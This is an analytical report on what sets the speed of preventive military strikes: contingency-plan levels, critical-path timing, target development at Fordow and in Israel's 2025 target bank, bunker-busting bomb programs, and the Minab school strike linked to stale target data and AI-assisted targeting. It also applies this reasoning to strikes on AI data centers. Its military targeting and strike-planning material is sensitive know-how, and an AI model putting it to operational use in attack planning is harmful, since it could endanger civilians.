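# How contingency plans and rehearsals determine the speed of preventive military strikes

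## What has to happen before a strike, and which parts can be done in advance

A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability later, when the rival is not about to attack. Nuclear sites have been prominent targets. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel struck Iran in 2025 and 2026. Some militaries can carry out such a strike within hours of the go order, the leader's final instruction to proceed, because they have already done most of the work. Analysts have found the target and worked out how to destroy it, engineers have built a weapon for it if none existed, commanders have moved forces within reach, and crews have practised the mission. Some of this work may have been done years earlier. How much time each preparation saves matters to any government that might launch or suffer such a strike, and people have recently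 begun to ask the same question about strikes on the data centers where companies train artificial intelligence.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

In a preemptive strike, the attacker believes the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, uses Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War, as the archetype. In a preventive strike, according to the study, the attacker expects a fight eventually and would rather have it now, usually because the military balance is about to shift in the enemy's favor. The study's classic example is the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Official language often blurs the two, as the 2002 US National Security Strategy did by calling both "preemption." The RAND study itself treats them as ends of a continuum.

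A military planning a preventive strike can have more time to prepare than one planning a preemptive strike, which must act before the enemy finishes its own preparations. The preventive attacker can choose its date, provided it strikes before the rival's new capability arrives or moves out of reach. That may allow years, long enough to prepare thoroughly, but a military that prepares slowly can still miss the deadline.

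### What a contingency plan contains

A contingency plan is a plan that a military staff writes in advance for an event that may never happen. The US armed forces publish their rules for writing one, so American doctrine is the easiest to study. Its central manual, *JP 5-0*, sets out seven steps. The staff receives an instruction to plan, analyzes the mission, drafts several courses of action, war-games and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the plan or order.

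Staffs follow the same planning steps in peacetime and in a crisis. The 2017 edition of *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning* dropped the labels "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning (Townsend, 2017), though the use of assumptions, the decision points and the product still differ. Staffs that plan in peacetime are therefore doing crisis planning early, and under pressure they can at least shorten any step they have already completed.

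Plans vary a good deal in detail, and the Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes four levels. The right-hand column below follows from what each level leaves out.

| Level | What the plan contains | What the planner must still do in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's estimate | Several courses of action, perhaps only as a briefing or memorandum | Help the commander choose one, then work out forces, support and schedule almost from nothing |
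| 2. Base plan | Concept of operations, major forces, concepts of support, expected timeline | Write the annexes and build a deployment schedule |
| 3. Concept plan | An operation plan in abbreviated form, sometimes with a deployment schedule | Expand or alter it, often considerably, and complete the schedule |
| 4. Operation plan | Full concept of operations, all annexes, specific forces and resources, a deployment schedule with arrival estimates | Check the assumptions, adapt the plan to the actual event, obtain real units |

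The less detailed plans lack a deployment schedule, formally called time-phased force and deployment data. Transport staffs need it to know which units to move, in what order, and when they should arrive. A raid by a few aircraft from their home base may need only a minimal schedule, but nobody can give a leader a reliable date without one for an operation that needs ships, tankers and ground troops from several places.

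Even a level 4 plan leaves work to do, partly because its forces are to some extent hypothetical. Planners begin with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Adaptive Planning and Execution Overview and Policy Framework* (2019) calls preferred forces, which are assumptions and don't commit any units. Contingency sourcing later identifies units that could fill the list, but it reflects conditions only at the time it is done. Real units are committed only at execution. The commander can use forces already assigned to the command but must ask the Secretary of Defense for any others. The Secretary weighs that request against current and possible future operations. Deployment orders then go down the chain of command, and the organizations providing the units plan their movement.

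The event will also differ from the one the staff planned for. Doctrine text in The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning* requires planners to modify a contingency plan to fit actual conditions, and lets them refine and execute an existing plan if it closely resembles the new situation. According to *JP 5-0*, the decision often comes up as a review of options in a developing crisis, so leaders may not ask for a plan by name. The manual suggests shortening the handover from planners to the crisis staff through measures including rehearsals for the most likely contingencies, a condensed book of options, and checklists arranged by staff function and timeline.

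*JP 5-0* also requires planners to rely only on forces and capabilities that exist now. If no existing weapon can destroy a deeply buried site, more staff work will not solve the problem. Someone has to develop a purpose-built weapon for that target or class of targets, which may take longer than everything else combined.

### A model of the delay

The order-to-strike interval is the time from the go order until the first weapon or the raiding force arrives. As a simple approximation, it equals the time needed to finish the longest chain of remaining preparations, plus travel time. In a chain, each task must wait for the one before. Staffs can work on independent tasks at the same time, so only the slowest adds to the delay. Project managers call the longest chain the critical path.

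Here is an invented example; no real operation supplied the numbers. Target development, the work that turns a suspected site into one that a military can attack with known weapons and aim points, takes 200 days. Getting forces into position takes 45 days and can proceed in parallel. Rehearsal, meaning practice of this specific operation, takes 20 days and cannot start until both are complete. Travel to the target takes 1 day. If nothing is ready when the order comes:

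interval = max(200, 45) + 20 + 1 = 221 days

| Finished before the order | Calculation | Order-to-strike interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | max(200, 45) + 20 + 1 | 221 days |
| Forces only | max(200, 0) + 20 + 1 | 221 days |
| Targets only | max(0, 45) + 20 + 1 | 66 days |
| Targets and forces | 0 + 20 + 1 | 21 days |
| Targets, forces and rehearsal | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 day |

The time a preparation saves depends on which other tasks remain. As the second row shows, a government saves no time by moving its ships and aircraft forward while its analysts still have 200 days of target work ahead, though it spends money and may alarm its rival. Finishing the target work in advance saves 155 days rather than the full 200, because the 45 days of force movement, which would otherwise take place during the target work, become the longest remaining task.

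The slowest forces also set the timing of American plans in the early 1960s to invade Cuba, though an invasion is far larger than a strike. *Memorandum for the Record*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, describes two plans, the larger with 53,000 Army troops. Both needed 18 days from the decision, although some forces could be ready in 4 to 24 hours.

One way to invade sooner was to land the first troops without waiting for the rest. Government staff notes on The Black Vault, a website that republishes official records, compare two plans for invading Cuba. Operation Plan 314 called for simultaneous landings by sea and air within 18 days of the order. Operation Plan 316 put airborne troops on the island within 5 days, and the rest followed more gradually. Starting 13 days earlier meant starting with a weaker force.

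That remedy could fail for units that were too far away. On October 15, 1962, the Joint Chiefs heard that a Marine regimental landing team on the West Coast would need 20 days' notice and an 18-day voyage, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 15*. If the voyage began only after the notice period, the Marines would have needed 38 days to reach Cuba. To include them in an 18-day operation, a commander would have had to start moving them before any decision to invade.

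The model treats each duration as fixed, but in practice commanders can shorten them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow planners who are short of time to compress planning functions, run them in parallel or leave some out. In the invented case, a leader who skips rehearsal after the targets and forces are ready can strike in 1 day instead of 21, but accepts a higher chance of failure. Preparations can also lapse when a rival moves equipment, a unit trained for the mission rotates home or a deployment schedule goes out of date. The affected task then has to be redone, and its days are added back to the total. A military that could strike within a day in March may need two months by December, even if no one decided to stand down.

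### When preparation runs alongside deliberation

Outside observers seldom know when a leader gave the order to strike, but they usually know what provoked it. They therefore measure the trigger-to-strike interval, which is the time from the event or discovery that prompted action to the strike itself. This interval includes the weeks in which leaders argue, consult allies or try diplomacy, and the military can use those weeks to prepare.

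In the invented case where the targets are finished, 65 days of preparation remain before the 1 day of travel. If leaders deliberate for 70 days while the military prepares, the forces are ready on day 65, the order comes on day 70, and the strike lands on day 71. A military that was fully ready from the start would also have struck on day 71. Both the trigger-to-strike interval and the 1-day order-to-strike interval are the same in the two cases, so neither can be used to tell how long preparation took. The order-to-strike interval shows only that preparation was complete by the time of the order.

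Advance preparation speeds up a strike when leaders decide quickly. If they decide in 10 days, the ready military strikes on day 11, while the other still has 55 days of preparation left and strikes on day 66.

The Cuban Missile Crisis, which the RAND study includes among its American cases of preventive attack, has an unusually full record of preparation during deliberation. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* show that on September 21, 1962, about three weeks before the missiles were found, President Kennedy asked Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to make sure that the Cuban contingency plans were up to date. Kennedy also raised the idea of building a model of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile site, because the chiefs disagreed about how many aircraft they would lose in an attack on the real ones. American reconnaissance found the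 nuclear missiles on October 14 and 15. Two days later, an aide to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs listed gaps that still needed thought, including the reaction times for a blockade.

By October 21 Kennedy had a draft speech announcing a naval quarantine, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told his colleagues that there would be no air strike, though one was "in the offing". Although the leadership had chosen a milder option than invasion, the services received instructions at the same meeting to cut the time for executing Operation Plan 316, the invasion plan, from seven days to five, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. The build-up took just under two weeks and filled much of southern Florida. HistoryNet describes it as the largest short-term mobilization between the Second World War and Desert Storm in 1991. On October 27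 the chiefs proposed air strikes and an invasion. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced the missiles' withdrawal the next day.

If Kennedy had accepted the chiefs' proposal, historians would probably write that the attack came about two weeks after the discovery of the missiles in Cuba. That interval would have depended on how long the White House debated at least as much as on how fast the armed forces could act, and it would not have included the previous year's planning.

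Not all preparation can run in parallel with leaders' deliberations, because some steps are too visible or too costly to take before a decision. McNamara told the chiefs on October 15 that he would not mobilize reserve air squadrons until air strikes began, and everyone present agreed. Such steps remain to be done between the order and the strike, however long leaders deliberate.

### AI data centers and warning time

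A data center is a building or campus full of networked computers, with the power and cooling to run them. A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, in one or more data centers, that a developer uses together to train a model. Training a large model can take weeks or months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and developers may disagree about whether a given system qualifies. A state that expects AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage has a motive for preventive attack. According to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a thesis from 2025, states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI.

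Warning before such a breakthrough might be short. A large training cluster takes a long time to build and draws a great deal of power, so a rival can often locate the site well in advance. It is much harder to see what the chips are computing, because the building looks the same from above however capable the model inside is, and a better training method can raise a model's abilities without new construction. The developer may learn what a model can do only by testing it, and may then keep the result secret. If AI systems take over much of the research, advances could also come faster than intelligence agencies can report them. The warning would be longer if progress were gradual, or if news of it leaked through staff and published results.

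Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state learns of a rival's approaching breakthrough 30 days before a strike would come too late, and that it starts preparing only when its leader gives the order. If the state needs 66 days to get from order to strike, it cannot act in time even if the leader decides within the hour. If it needs 21 days, the leader has 9 days to check the intelligence and try diplomacy before giving the order, compared with 29 days if it needs only 1.

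## Target development: turning a suspected site into one that can be attacked

How long it takes to develop a target depends on how much the attacker needs to know about it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual on targeting, staffs can develop a target that appears unexpectedly during a war, such as a newly located enemy leader, within the current planning period of about 24 hours. By contrast, two specialists at a Pentagon agency studied a single Iranian uranium enrichment plant for some 15 years, though the steps are roughly the same in both cases.

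### The steps in order

Analysts usually start with a system rather than a building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a companion instruction, uses the fuel industry as an example. The industry is a target system, and oil distribution is one of its components. A single fuel plant is a target. Its distillation units may be the critical element, the part that lets the plant perform its main function. The aimpoint is the spot where the weapon should land.

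Analysts work out which sites to look for by starting with the whole system and working down to its parts, though they can also find a site by chance when a satellite photographs unexplained digging. Once they have a candidate, they open an electronic target folder to hold its intelligence, planning and legal information. US regional commands keep target databases, and sometimes full folders, for their contingency plans, so staffs can do much of this work in peacetime.

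Next, analysts establish what the site does. Whether commanders may attack it depends largely on its function, because a valid target must serve the enemy in a way that bears on the commander's objectives, and attacking it must be lawful. Function is often harder to establish than location. Overhead pictures show roofs, roads and vehicles, but a building can change its use without changing much on the outside. Data centers present the same difficulty.

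Analysts then choose what to disable. *JP 3-60* tells them to weigh how critical and how vulnerable each target is. Criticality covers the target's value and output, how soon the enemy would feel its loss, and the time and cost of repair. Vulnerability covers spare capacity, stockpiles, dispersion, mobility, defenses and physical construction. Repair time matters a great deal in a preventive strike, because the attacker mainly wants to delay the rival. Machinery that takes two years to replace is therefore a better target than an entrance the rival can dig out in a month.

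Weaponeering, or matching weapons to the target, means calculating how many weapons of a given type will produce the desired effect. Planners pair each weak point with the available weapons, discard infeasible pairings, and estimate the effects of the rest. The estimates hold only for the assumed conditions, and fairly small differences at the target can make them wrong. They also don't account for whether the aircraft will survive long enough to reach the target. The manual reserves the most detailed calculations for high-priority targets, so many folders in a command's database may not contain them.

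In the same phase, trained and certified staff estimate the risk to civilians and civilian property. They need to know who uses the target and the buildings around it. Commanders also keep a no-strike list of protected places, including hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the conflict.

Approval comes in stages. A validation board or similar body checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. It then adds the target either to a list of targets that may be attacked or to a restricted list that sets conditions on attacking them. Formally, this happens before detailed weapons planning, but in practice the phases overlap. The commander later approves a prioritized list for a set period.

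Before validation, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target, which means checking that it is what the folder describes. *JP 3-60* advises against vetting every target, since that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the sites that analysts are most likely to misidentify.

*Target Development Standards* treats updating a target folder as continuous work because the folder describes a site as it was when someone last looked. Even a well-chosen critical element may stop being critical if the site no longer performs its main function.

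A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. That standard leaves room for judgment. In a crisis, staffs may shorten the system analysis, and they need not develop a short-notice target in as much detail as one prepared in advance. A government can therefore save time by accepting less detailed target folders. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, the risks include misidentified targets, badly chosen aimpoints and, in extreme cases, strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

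### Fordow, a file kept since 2009

Fordow is an enrichment plant under a mountain about 60 miles south of Tehran. Iran began building it in 2006, according to Gordon's *Smackdown in Iran*. Three years later, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists in weapons of mass destruction and underground targets, assigned an officer to the site. The Pentagon's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025) relays the account that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave after the strike. The officer went into a vault, saw photographs and highly classified intelligence of a large construction project, and was told to study it with the intelligence agencies. A colleague soon joined the work.

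The pair watched the Iranians dig and studied the geology, the discarded material, the source of the building materials, the ventilation and exhaust shafts, the electrical systems, and each piece of equipment that went in or came out. Extra staff could not have sped up all of this work, because analysts can photograph a spoil heap or count the machines passing through an entrance only during construction. Anyone who starts later depends on what others happened to record.

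The two concluded that the United States had no weapon that could reach the chambers, and they worked with industry on the 30,000-pound bomb that B-2 bombers dropped in June 2025. The bombers attacked through the two main ventilation shafts, which Iran had capped with concrete days earlier, after Israel began its own air war. The planners knew about the caps and allowed for them in a plan based on years of study. At each shaft, the first of six bombs blew off the cover, the next four went deep into the facility, and the sixth was a backup.

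Even so, the attackers may not have destroyed everything that mattered. Satellite images showed trucks outside the entrance days before the attack, and Gordon reports that it remained unclear whether Iran had moved enriched uranium out. Planners have to update a target's file when its contents change, as well as when its structure does.

The Fordow file was probably usable well before 2025, with the rest of the 15 years going to upkeep, weapon tests and waiting for a president who wanted to attack. The core work of keeping it current also took few people. Two people working for 15 years put in about 30 years of labor, roughly what 120 people would put in over three months. Israel assigned about 120 people to its own target list.

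### Israel's target bank

A target bank is a stock of targets developed ahead of a war. In late October 2024, Israeli military intelligence began building one for a wide air war on Iran, according to officials quoted in Ynet's *Behind Israel's crippling opening blow in Iran*. The first phase involved about 120 people from the air force and Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Teams met 10 hours a day for several weeks to decide which losses would harm Iran most. They looked at missiles, drones, nuclear facilities, command posts, economic and industrial sites, and leaders.

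By January 2025 the effort had stalled. One official said the staff had hoped for a single breakthrough that would open up everything else, but it never came. They split into smaller teams with narrower problems, such as finding command centers or tracking the truck drivers who moved mobile launchers. In February they broke through, and the target bank grew quickly. Israel struck on June 13, about seven and a half months after the work began.

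According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, 120 intelligence and air force officials met in November 2024 and drew up a list of more than 250 targets. If both accounts are right, much of the list existed before the January stall, which suggests that deciding whom and what to attack was easier than learning how to find and hit them.

One official told Ynet that there had been "no existing plan for a kinetic war like the one unfolding now," because Israel had relied largely on covert operations. This is compatible with the Wall Street Journal's account, which traces the operation's origins to the mid-1990s and cites sources who said that some of the plans went back more than a decade.

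According to JNS's *The untold story of the Iran war*, first published by the newspaper Israel Hayom, Israel had spent years planning attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, and those plans had shaped which forces it built up over two decades. In October 2024 planners discarded them because they wanted a campaign rather than a pinpoint strike. Much of what the new plan drew on already existed, including aircraft, long-range training, a spy network and years of reporting on Iranian sites.

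Some of the target work also began before the plan. Military intelligence had shifted people and resources to Iran in the early 2020s. In the spring of 2023, about 18 months before the target bank, the air force set up a small team, mostly reservists, to work out how to win control of Iranian airspace. The team received a growing list of Iranian air-defense batteries. A state without such a head start would probably have needed much longer than seven and a half months.

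The target work may not have taken all of that time. Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024, the fall of the Syrian government then opened a flight path, and Mossad agents spent months smuggling in drones. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his advisers made the final decision on June 9, four days before the attack. The public accounts also rely heavily on unnamed officials who were looking back on a success and may have wanted credit for both planning far ahead and improvising quickly.

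Israel could speed up the work by adding people because it had many targets that could be studied separately, with one team on launchers and another on radars. At Fordow, two specialists studied a single site whose most important details emerged only as Iran built it.

### How a target file goes out of date

Target files on people can go out of date within hours. Israel planned to kill Iran's senior commanders while they were together. As Israeli aircraft approached on June 13, the leaders of the Iranian air force suddenly began to move, and Israeli generals feared that the plan had failed. The Iranian leaders then gathered in one place, and the attack went ahead.

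It is tempting not to update a building's target file, because the building doesn't move. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

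The school building once belonged to an adjacent Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Just Security, the Iranians fenced it off, painted it in bright colors and added playgrounds between 2013 and 2016. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still had it labeled as a military target from its earlier use.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Others later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. The platform that staffs use for target development also displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Officials bypassed these for "expediency," three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings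 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). News of the change at Minab had still not reached the planners after seven years, although news of a change at Fordow had reached them within days.

Wartime haste may explain part of this. American officials check target data before a strike but sometimes skip the check in the opening days of a war, according to The New York Times (2026). However, the provincial governor said the school was struck only about an hour after the bombing began, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. A target hit that early was almost certainly listed before the war, when staffs had more time to recheck it.

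An outdated label can also cause later safeguards to fail. The no-strike list protects a school only if someone has recorded the building as one. A commander has little reason to request vetting for what looks like an ordinary naval facility. The estimate of civilian harm would start from the same mistake, with the school counted as the target and its pupils left out.

Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the software they used to catch such errors by flagging outdated or inconsistent information, according to US officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. The software was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Even if that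 fairly describes Palantir's duties, Central Command still needed someone to check the information.

The Pentagon has not published an explanation. By March 11 it had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On November 26, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials talking to reporters.

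### What Maven speeds up

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts options for the attack, including direction and munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these uses at a Palantir conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. With Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Anthropic's AI model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

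These numbers are far larger than the 250 or so targets on Israel's list of November 2024. Central Command already had years of files on Iran, including the Minab entry, so the numbers do not mean that anyone developed 1,000 targets from nothing in a day. Software can retrieve, rank and assign existing targets very quickly. The table compares its likely benefits with what remains slow at each step.

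| Step | What software can speed up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the site | Searching images and signals | Collecting them, especially on hidden sites |
| Understanding its function | Comparing new evidence with old | Watching activity over time, recruiting sources, settling ambiguous cases |
| Choosing what to disable | Recognizing familiar layouts and equipment | Learning the inside of a buried or closed site |
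| Matching weapons | Pairing targets with available munitions and units | Testing against unusual structures |
| Estimating civilian harm | Running standard calculations | Finding out who uses the buildings now |
| Approval | Assembling the evidence | Reading it and questioning it |
| Upkeep | Flagging old or conflicting entries | Getting fresh evidence and correcting every linked record |

When software speeds up only some of the steps, work piles up at the others. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, and an analyst needs four hours to confirm what each building is now. Fifty analysts working 10 hours a day would need eight days to do the 4,000 hours of checking. If the commander wants the whole list checked in one day, they can spend only 30 minutes on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators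 have very little time to review the intelligence, and "the consequence is that mistakes will be made."

Better software could also help with the checking. A program that compared each entry with recent commercial images might well have flagged the school, whose painted walls and soccer field were visible in pictures from 2018. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can make that kind of error faster.

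The time a tool like Maven saves also depends on the kind of strike. Israel's planners cross-referenced thousands of intelligence sources to map Iran's air defenses, and software could plausibly have cut weeks or months from that job. It saves much less time when planning a preventive strike on one or two deeply buried sites, because the target list is short. Maven could have sorted the photographs of Fordow faster than two people, but analysts would still have had to wait for Iran to dig.

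## Weapons built for one kind of target

If a military has no bomb that can reach the target, it must wait for engineers to design, test and build one, and even with a perfect plan, the time from order to strike can't be shorter than that wait.

Suppose the invented 221-day example also needed a new weapon, and that engineers could work on it while analysts studied the target. A weapon that took 33 days, as the GBU-28 bunker buster did in 1991, would not lengthen the interval, because target development takes 200 days. The US Air Force waited about seven years for its first GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, the 30,000-pound bomb later dropped on Fordow. A wait that long would raise the interval to 2,576 days.

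Israel ran into this problem in June 2025. Its most powerful penetrating bombs were GBU-28s, which can get through about 100 feet of earth or 22 feet of reinforced concrete, according to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, a think-tank study of the campaign. The Fordow plant lies under 260 to 300 feet of rock, according to Scientific American. Despite its work on targets, Israel apparently did not strike the plant until American bombers had hit it, and then struck the access roads and an entrance.

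### The GBU-57 before and after the Fordow briefing

After the raid, General Caine presented the GBU-57 as a product of the Fordow study that began in 2009, according to the Pentagon. Much of the work on the bomb was done before then.

American defense leaders had worried since the late 1990s about weapons work in bunkers too deep to bomb, which both North Korea and Iran were building (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Weapons of Operation Midnight Hammer*). Officials considered low-yield nuclear weapons but feared that using one would look escalatory. A 1999 analysis found that the GBU-28's warhead could threaten most buried targets (Lauden 2005, *BLU-122 Warhead Program*). The deepest sites remained out of reach. By April 2002 the Air Force had a plan for a 30,000-pound bomb called Big BLU (Cole 2002, *Air Weapons*). After strikes on Iraq the next year showed that existing bombs didn't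 penetrate deeply enough, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency started the GBU-57 program (Parsch 2024, *Boeing GBU-57/B MOP*).

Tests of the Massive Ordnance Penetrator began in 2004. In March 2007, after nearly three years of planning, engineers set off one of the bombs inside a test tunnel in New Mexico. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *First Massive Ordnance Penetrator Explosive Test Successful* (2007) describes the program as a $30 million technology project that might someday support a purchase. Flight tests followed in 2008.

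All of this came before the 2009 briefing, and the program probably began before Iran broke ground at Fordow. Construction is usually said to have started in 2006, though Iran says 2007 and some intelligence reports suggest 2002. American agencies may have known of the site before they briefed the first specialist, so the program could have been secretly connected to Fordow. But the public record suggests it was meant for a broader class of targets that no existing conventional bomb could destroy.

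In 2009 the Pentagon cited an "urgent operational need" to speed up development of the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb, amid concern about Iran and North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing delivers first batch of 30,000-pound bombs to Air Force*. Boeing received contracts that year to fit the bomb to aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015) says the Air Force took over the project as a fast-track program in February 2010. The bomb still missed its planned mid-2010 date, Defense Industry Daily reported. Boeing delivered the first ones in the fall of 2011.

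The Air Force therefore had a usable bomb about two years after the briefing. If engineers had started from nothing in 2009 and worked at the same pace, the first deliveries would have come around 2016. An emergency program might have delivered bombs sooner, but the earlier work probably saved several years.

### From first delivery to combat

The bomb delivered in 2011 needed much more work. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that engineers had redesigned parts of it after tests between 2008 and 2012. The Air Force ordered upgrades in 2012 to close a gap in the bomb's performance against specific targets, which suggests that the first version could not reliably destroy all of them.

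Northrop Grumman modified the B-2 stealth bomber to carry two GBU-57s. Engineers had first tested the bomb from the older B-52 but always intended it for the B-2, because they expected strong air defenses around such valuable sites. In 2016 and 2017, B-2s dropped five bombs on representative targets to test upgrades. A January 2017 test partly failed. DOT&E traced the failure to improper tactics under particular conditions, asked the Air Force to find the root cause, and recommended better computer models for planning attacks.

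Computer models matter because each full-scale test uses up a scarce bomb and needs a realistic tunnel as a target. Caine claimed that the program's scientists were once the biggest users of supercomputer time in the United States, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘15 Years of Incredible Work’*. He also mentioned hundreds of test shots and many full-scale drops.

The need to build practice tunnels also delayed testing. In 2018 the Air Force started work on a "smart" fuze, meant to make the bomb effective even when analysts are unsure of a chamber's depth or layout. Funding changes, contract problems over the practice targets and modifications to the B-2 held up tests planned for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, according to DOT&E's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP) Modification*. The targets did not start being built until fiscal 2025, and after the raid DOT&E was still recommending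 that the Air Force finish testing the fuze. In 2024 the Air Force was still fixing a problem with how the bomb worked with the B-2, according to The War Zone's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Grows More Potent*.

It is therefore hard to say exactly when the United States became able to destroy Fordow. A president could have sent the bombers in 2012, with a less proven weapon and a higher chance of failure. In June 2025, B-2s dropped 12 bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, another enrichment site. According to published estimates, the bomb penetrates about 200 feet, less than the thickness of the rock above Fordow. This is probably why planners sent several bombs down each ventilation shaft.

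### How badly the bombs damaged Fordow

Caine said all 14 bombs "functioned as designed," which he explained as "meaning they exploded." He left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

In an early report that soon leaked, the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the attack might have set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The agency found the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, largely intact, according to Euronews (2025). President Trump insisted that the strikes had destroyed the sites. The agency had low confidence in the report, which relied on information from the first 24 hours, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA chief*. Even in this assessment, the most skeptical official American one, the agency rated the damage at Fordow as "moderate" but enough to make the plant inoperable.

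Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), at first said that nobody could fully assess the underground damage, according to The New Arab's *Did US destroy Fordow or just delay Iran nuclear programme*. Within days he concluded that the centrifuges no longer worked, because vibration from such powerful bombs would have wrecked them. No inspector had gone inside, so he based this conclusion on the physics of the machines. He still said that "annihilated" was "too much," the Washington Examiner's *Centrifuges at Iran’s Fordow ‘no longer operational,’ Grossi says* reported.

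Later assessments mostly pointed to heavy damage. In September 2025 the IAEA, citing satellite images, wrote that Fordow had "suffered very significant damage," according to Iran International. Five months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan largely destroyed, and little significant activity at the sites since. In March 2026 FPRI judged that the bombs had probably severely damaged or destroyed Fordow, but cautioned that commercial satellite images alone can't show the extent of the damage.

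The bombs very likely put Fordow out of operation, but they may have delayed the whole nuclear program only briefly, because it also depended on equipment elsewhere and on enriched uranium that Iran may have moved. Even a weapon that destroys its target may delay a program for less time than the weapon took to develop.

### The GBU-28, built during a war

In October 1990, with war against Iraq likely, an Air Force general told planners at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to look for ways to destroy deep bunkers. They considered 11 options, including a pilotless airliner. None could be ready by January 15, the likely start date, according to *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster* (Kopp, 2005).

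Snyder (2011) writes in *Twenty-three days...a point in time* that when the air war began on January 17, 1991, 2,000-pound bombs bounced off Iraqi command bunkers. A former Army officer working for Lockheed, the bomb designer, remembered that the Army had a stock of old howitzer barrels, whose steel closely resembled that of existing bomb casings. On January 25 the Air Force asked for some of the barrels, and machinists at Watervliet Arsenal in New York worked around the clock to turn them into casings.

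Commanders approved the design in mid-February, and the first casings reached Eglin within days. Engineers dropped one test bomb on February 24, and it buried itself more than 100 feet deep. On February 27 two F-111 bombers attacked a bunker complex at Taji, near Baghdad. The first bomb missed, and the second destroyed its target. Development took two weeks from the approval, or 33 days from the request for barrels. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives a figure of 28 days.

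| | GBU-28 | GBU-57 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4,700 pounds | 30,000 pounds |
| Intended targets | Bunkers under 30 to 50 feet of soil, with a concrete slab | Sites some 200 feet underground, in rock |
| Main parts | Old gun barrels, nosecones and guidance kits from other bombs | New casing of special steel, satellite guidance, later a new fuze |
| Aircraft | F-111s, in skies the coalition controlled | B-2s, able to enter defended airspace |
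| Full-scale drops before combat | One | Many, over more than a decade |
| Time to first combat use | 33 days | About 21 years |

The parts came from existing stocks and production lines. Workers took nosecones from another bomb's production run, and Texas Instruments adapted an existing guidance kit with new software. Lockheed could start at once because the Air Force used a contract already in place. The requirement was also simpler, since the bomb had to penetrate soil and concrete rather than a mountain, and control of the air meant ordinary bombers could deliver it.

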